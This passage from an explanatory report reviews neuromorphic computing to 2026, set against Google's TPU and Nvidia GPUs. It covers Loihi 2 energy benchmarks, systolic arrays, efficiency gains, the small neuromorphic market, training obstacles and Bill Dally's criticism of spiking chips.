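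The adapted model was also less capable, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for the 500-million-parameter model. The hardware did not cause this gap, since reducing the numbers to Loihi 2's precision did not lower accuracy in a GPU simulation, and a conventional model with the same size and training as the adapted one scored only 41.1%. But a buyer would still be comparing a less capable model with a better one. The savings are also weak evidence about one-bit spikes, because the model's signals had 16 bits. Abreu and colleagues attribute the model's steady energy use on long texts partly to storing its weights and states inside the cores.

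Continual learning is closer to what AI100 had in mind when it wrote of training on neuromorphic hardware. The system must learn from new examples one at a time as they arrive, so it can't train on them in batches. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) compared a spiking network on the chip with other learning methods on the Jetson and found that Loihi 2 was faster and used less energy, whether the Jetson used 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. The methods it compared mostly learned by making small changes, such as adjusting a stored prototype of a category. This is useful for a robot that encounters new objects, but much easier than training a whole deep network by backpropagation.

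The energy figures in that comparison cover only dynamic energy, which excludes what a device uses when idle. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) used the same measure for sparse coding, in which neurons compete to describe an image with as few active units as possible. Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy than a GPU in every representative setting, but the GPU was faster, often by a wide margin. Leaving out idle power favours Loihi 2 because the slower chip must stay on longer to finish the job.

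### Making the ratios comparable

A new chip's measured advantage can be very large when the task suits it and the baseline is weak. In July 2026, researchers at Peking University reported a memristor chip that was up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 on one task. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance can store a weight. The current through it is the product of the applied voltage and the stored value, so the memory itself does the multiplication. The 478-fold figure is a best case for speed, and it doesn't establish an equal energy saving or the same speedup on other tasks. The A100 is also a 2020 design that works best on large batches. In IBM's language-model test, the A100's output rose from 282 to 3,190 tokens per second when the batch grew from 1 to 64, so batch size alone could change a ratio elevenfold.

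Researchers from universities and companies jointly developed the NeuroBench benchmark to make such results comparable. It has common tasks and two sets of measurements. For algorithms, researchers can use any computer and report accuracy, memory use, the share of inactive units and the number of operations per input. For complete systems, they run the task on the actual hardware and measure speed and energy use. The separation matters because, as the break-even calculation shows, a low operation count doesn't guarantee low energy use.

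### Robustness

AI100 mentioned two aims, efficiency and robustness, and robustness has been tested much less. Yan and colleagues added random noise to test images, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range. A spiking network's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images from 10 classes and by 17 points on images from 100. This shows that spikes alone don't protect a network from noisy input. Yan and colleagues did not report how much accuracy the matching conventional networks lost, so the test doesn't settle whether spikes make a network more or less robust.

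Bhattacharjee and colleagues found spiking networks vulnerable to imperfections in analog in-memory circuits, whereas AI100 had hoped brain-inspired hardware would tolerate faults. The BrainScaleS network coped with uneven analog neurons, but the team had trained it on those same neurons, which let it adjust to their flaws. This result doesn't show whether the network could cope with parts that fail later.

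## What neural networks ran on by 2026

The energy argument for neuromorphic hardware has a fifth premise, that conventional chips would not make similar savings by other means. The AI100 panel did not state it. In May 2016, four months before the panel's report came out, Google announced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an early test of this premise because it cuts data movement without imitating neurons.

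### Google's TPU

Google developed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) because it projected in 2013 that its data centres would have to double their computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google's engineers designed the chip and had it working in data centres within 15 months, in 2015. It handled only inference, and Google bought GPUs for training.

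The chip is built around a systolic array, a grid of simple circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours at regular intervals. The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns. The chip first loads one weight into each circuit. Inputs then enter from the left and move across the rows, while partial sums move down the columns. Each circuit multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to the sum from above.

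Suppose a two-by-two grid holds the weights 2 and 3 in its top row and 4 and 5 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 1 and 6. The second input enters one step after the first, so that it meets the right sum:

| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left circuit: 1 × 2 = 2 | Idle |
| 2 | Right circuit: 1 × 3 = 3 | Left circuit: 2 + 6 × 4 = 26 |
| 3 | Free for later inputs | Right circuit: 3 + 6 × 5 = 33 |

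The outputs are 26 and 33. On the full grid, the chip reads each input from its buffer once, uses it 256 times, and sends no partial sums back to the buffer. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic does.

The TPU also used 8-bit integers, which take about a sixth as much energy to multiply as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Its most common type of network ran in batches of up to 200 inputs, so each weight read from main memory could be used in up to 200 multiplications. Even with 200, the read took about four times as much energy as all the multiplications combined, by Horowitz's lower figure.

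The TPU was still not neuromorphic. It stored its weights in a separate 8-gigabyte memory, and its power use was almost the opposite of event-driven. At 10% of full load on one of the test networks, it drew 88% of full power. Jouppi and colleagues attributed this to the short design schedule, which left no time for many energy-saving features.

The TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the Nvidia K80 GPU and Intel Haswell processor that Google used at the time. The paper's headline figure of 30 to 80 times more operations per watt covers comparisons with both chips. Compared with the GPU alone, the TPU performed 25 to 29 times more operations per watt when counting only the accelerators, and 14 to 16 times more when counting whole servers. The K80 was a weak basis for comparison because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. On one network, Google's limit of 7 milliseconds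 per answer also restricted the K80 to batches of 16, while the TPU could process batches of 200.

The tests also supported the neuromorphic engineers' diagnosis. On average, the TPU's grid was idle 43% of the time because weights had not yet arrived. But Jouppi and colleagues estimated that a conventional remedy, the faster type of memory used in the K80, would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

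### How GPUs caught up

Nvidia took a similar approach in 2017, when it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes them as systolic too, although in Nvidia's version the weights also move through the grid.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, used figures for a 45-nanometre chip to explain why instructions that do more arithmetic save energy. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A GPU that does only one multiplication and addition per instruction therefore spends 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

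The table compares two breakdowns of progress, one covering ten years, from Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), and one covering twelve, from the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The 2026 figure for instructions is what remains after dividing out the other gains.

| Source of the gain in speed per GPU | Ten years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
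| Larger instructions | 12.5 times | About 13 times |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two chips sold as one GPU | None | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Skipping zeros provides a limited version of the saving expected from spikes. Nvidia's GPUs do it only when at least two of every four weights are zero, because the regular pattern keeps the hardware simple. The company had built an experimental chip, SCNN, to exploit zeros wherever they fell, but Dally called its method "almost exactly the wrong way of doing it". Sorting the scattered results added too much overhead. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023) advised designers to compute sparsely "but beware the overhead". Spiking chips have the same problem with overhead when they must address and route every spike.

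The 5,000-fold gain is in peak speed, and it compares 32-bit arithmetic with 4-bit arithmetic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a much smaller gain in energy efficiency, with leading AI chips doing about 10 times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. Even so, a neuromorphic chip that used a tenth of the energy of the best GPU for the same computation in 2016 would have lost its lead by 2026 unless it had also improved.

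These gains were enough for conventional chips to keep their market, but much of the original problem remained because moving data still took time and energy. When a language model writes for a single user, the GPU must reread every weight for each token and uses it only once per read. In 2026 Chen and colleagues, whose group includes engineers from Nvidia, Google and IBM, called for memory stacked directly on processors and a thousandfold gain in efficiency within ten years.

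Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, went further by running language models from on-chip memory. Groq's first chip holds about 230 megabytes, so a large model must be spread over hundreds of chips. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, and its third generation holds 44 gigabytes. Both companies place memory beside computation, as NorthPole does, but neither uses spikes. When a model is too big for the wafer, Cerebras machines can bring in weights from outside, so the company's move to on-chip memory is only partial.

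### The installed base

The AI Index estimates that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equal to that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia supplied about two thirds of the total, equal to 11.4 million H100s, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest.

The fourth-quarter figures look incomplete. In the report's chart, Nvidia's cumulative total rises by 720,000 between the third and fourth quarters, but the total for all companies rises by only 530,000, which can't happen unless some other company's figures were missing or revised. The third-quarter figures, 16.5 million in total and 64% from Nvidia, are probably more reliable.

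Stanford HAI also cautions that the data come from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, so they show trends rather than exact counts. The chart covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out Groq and Cerebras, and the chips in phones, cars and cameras. Because it measures computing power rather than the number of devices, even a billion tiny neuromorphic sensors might barely change the total. The chart is good evidence about data centres but can't show whether neuromorphic parts became common in everyday devices.

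A second chart counts notable AI models by the chip used to train them. Developers had trained 84 on Nvidia's A100, 69 on its V100, 44 on Google's TPU v3 and 28 each on the TPU v4 and the H100. The remaining named chips are all Nvidia GPUs. Another 54 models fall under "other", so the chart doesn't rule out neuromorphic chips, but none was common enough to be listed separately.

### What became of the neuromorphic machines

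IBM followed TrueNorth with NorthPole. Modha (2025), in *PNAS*, called it an "AI Accelerator", the usual term for its conventional competitors. The University of Manchester finished its million-core SpiNNaker machine in 2018 and then developed SpiNNaker2 with the Technical University of Dresden. SpiNNcloud, a Dresden company, sells SpiNNaker2 machines, mainly to research centres. BrainScaleS continued as a research platform at Heidelberg. Kwabena Boahen, who led the Neurogrid project, was still working towards a more efficient brain-like computer, according to Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022).

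Old manufacturing technology explains only some of this. According to *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic circuits, BrainScaleS and Neurogrid used 180-nanometre technology and SpiNNaker used 130-nanometre. But TrueNorth used 28-nanometre technology, as did Google's first TPU, and only the TPU was followed by a long line of commercial chips.

Intel became the best-known maker of neuromorphic chips after 2016, but its chips remained research tools. TokenRing's *The Brain-Inspired Revolution* (2026) reported the commercial release of a "Loihi 3" in January 2026. The Machine Herald's *Neuromorphic Computing Crosses the Production Threshold as Sandia Solves Physics* (2026), an article credited to an AI model, added that the chip had eight million neurons. Intel's pages don't confirm either report. In July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI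 Capabilities* listed Loihi 2, the eight-chip Kapoho Point board and Hala Point, but not Loihi 3.

That page also described Intel as moving the technology from research prototypes to products "over the coming years". Intel had used almost the same words when it announced Hala Point in 2024. Intel's research community then had more than 200 members, including universities, government laboratories and companies, but membership is free, so the count doesn't measure sales.

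Smaller companies do have products. BrainChip, which is listed in Australia, licenses its Akida design to other chip makers. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* names one licensee, Frontgrade Gaisler, which is adding Akida to chips for spacecraft. Innatera, from the Netherlands, and SynSense, founded in Zurich, sell small spiking chips that process sensor signals.

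The market for such products is tiny. The consultancy Yole Group put worldwide sales of neuromorphic sensors and processors combined at $28 million in 2024, according to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*. That is about half of what DARPA had spent on IBM's part of SyNAPSE ten years earlier. Even at a dollar per chip, it would amount to only 28 million chips, while manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year. Yole expected sales to reach about $822 million by 2029, which would require them to nearly double every year.

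### Why adoption stayed small

Training is the most basic obstacle. For a batch of examples, let X be the matrix of a layer's inputs, W its weights and Z = XW the weighted sums. Backpropagation starts from G, the matrix that gives the effect of each sum on the loss L, and calculates

∂L/∂W = XᵀG and ∂L/∂X = GWᵀ

The computer uses the first result to change the weights and the second to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. (The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.) Both calculations are matrix multiplications, like the forward step, so a chip that is good at one is good at all three.

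Spiking neurons are hard to train with backpropagation. A neuron's output is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. The slope that backpropagation needs is therefore zero almost everywhere. Researchers work around this by substituting a smooth slope during training, but they usually do the training on GPUs. The computer must also store each neuron's state at every time step, which takes more memory.

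Learning rules from biology avoid backpropagation. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when its input spike arrives just before the neuron fires and weaker when it arrives just after. Each synapse can apply the rule using information available at the synapse, which suits neuromorphic chips. However, TechTarget reports that such rules, used alone, have not matched the best results on large problems.

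Software widened the lead of GPUs and TPUs over neuromorphic chips. Nvidia began the project that became cuDNN, its deep learning library, in late 2010. Google made sure that programs written in its TensorFlow software could run on either GPUs or TPUs, so its developers could switch chips without rewriting their programs. Neuromorphic platforms mostly have their own separate tools. Immature software can make even a good chip much slower. Dally said that six months of tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on standard tests, with no change to the hardware. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, told an EE Times podcast that working hardware is "about 10% of the way there".

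Models also outgrew on-chip memory. Jouppi and colleagues tested networks with 5 to 52 million weights, of kinds that made up about 90% of the TPU's workload in July 2016. TrueNorth had 256 million synapses, although their weights were much coarser. By 2026, the largest published models had about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, these take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill more than 2,000 NorthPole chips without room for intermediate results. Three of Google's TPU v7 chips could hold them, based on the memory sizes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), slides by John Hennessy of Stanford. Stacked Kapoho Point boards have a limit of one billion weights, according to Intel's page.

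Hennessy's slides also show on-chip memory shrinking more slowly than processing circuits from one chip generation to the next. Memory placed beside computation therefore takes up relatively more chip area over time, whether or not the chip uses spikes.

### Dally's criticism and the replies

Dally has criticised neuromorphic computing for years. *NVIDIA disses alternative architectures at machine learning event* (De Maesschalck, 2018) reports that he dismissed it, along with analog and in-memory computing, at a 2018 conference. His employer, NVIDIA, sells the main alternative, so his opinion carries less weight than his reasons, which others can check.

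One reason is that a neuron that signals a value by counting spikes may need as many as 255 of them to send a number from 0 to 255, while a digital chip needs eight bits. Dally's slides therefore treat spikes as a number format, to be judged by its accuracy and the energy needed to store, move and multiply numbers in it. This is a strong argument against spike counts in dense networks, where most units are active. It is weaker against codes that use the timing of a single spike, and for sensors that produce no signal most of the time.

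Dally's other main complaint, according to TechTarget, is that spiking systems have not shown clear, repeatable gains on the tasks the industry uses to judge AI chips. The Loihi 2 results support him for large language models but not for live audio. The choice of tasks also favours GPUs. At the Singapore lecture, an audience member raised the "hardware lottery", the idea that algorithms succeed because they suit the available chips rather than because they are best. Dally called this "a very good thing" and asked why anyone would want to break it.

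Supporters of neuromorphic computing have mostly responded by focusing on different uses. In "Neuromorphic computing at scale" (2025), Kudithipudi and colleagues emphasise uses with tight limits on size, weight and power, and argue that large systems will need shared software and a wider community of users. Giacomo Indiveri told Physics World that the best uses were small devices that process sensor data continuously, such as a wristband that monitors for medical problems without a phone. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was sceptical about spikes but agreed that neuromorphic chips might have a role in such devices.

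Muir and Sheik, both of SynSense, respond more directly in "The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies" (2025). They argue that developers can now train spiking networks by gradient descent with open-source tools, and that newer chips use digital circuits, which are easier to put into products than analog ones. These points answer much of the objection about training and some of the one about software. They also support part of Dally's case, because the training method comes from conventional deep learning and the newer chips abandon the analog neurons that Mead wanted.

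Ralph Etienne-Cummings, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the complaint that the field has no "killer application", telling EE Times that researchers had demonstrated many uses in health and vision. Demonstrations show that the chips can do a job, but a manufacturer also needs them to beat a cheap conventional chip by enough to justify new tools and training. TechTarget found no compelling example of this in any product sold in large numbers.
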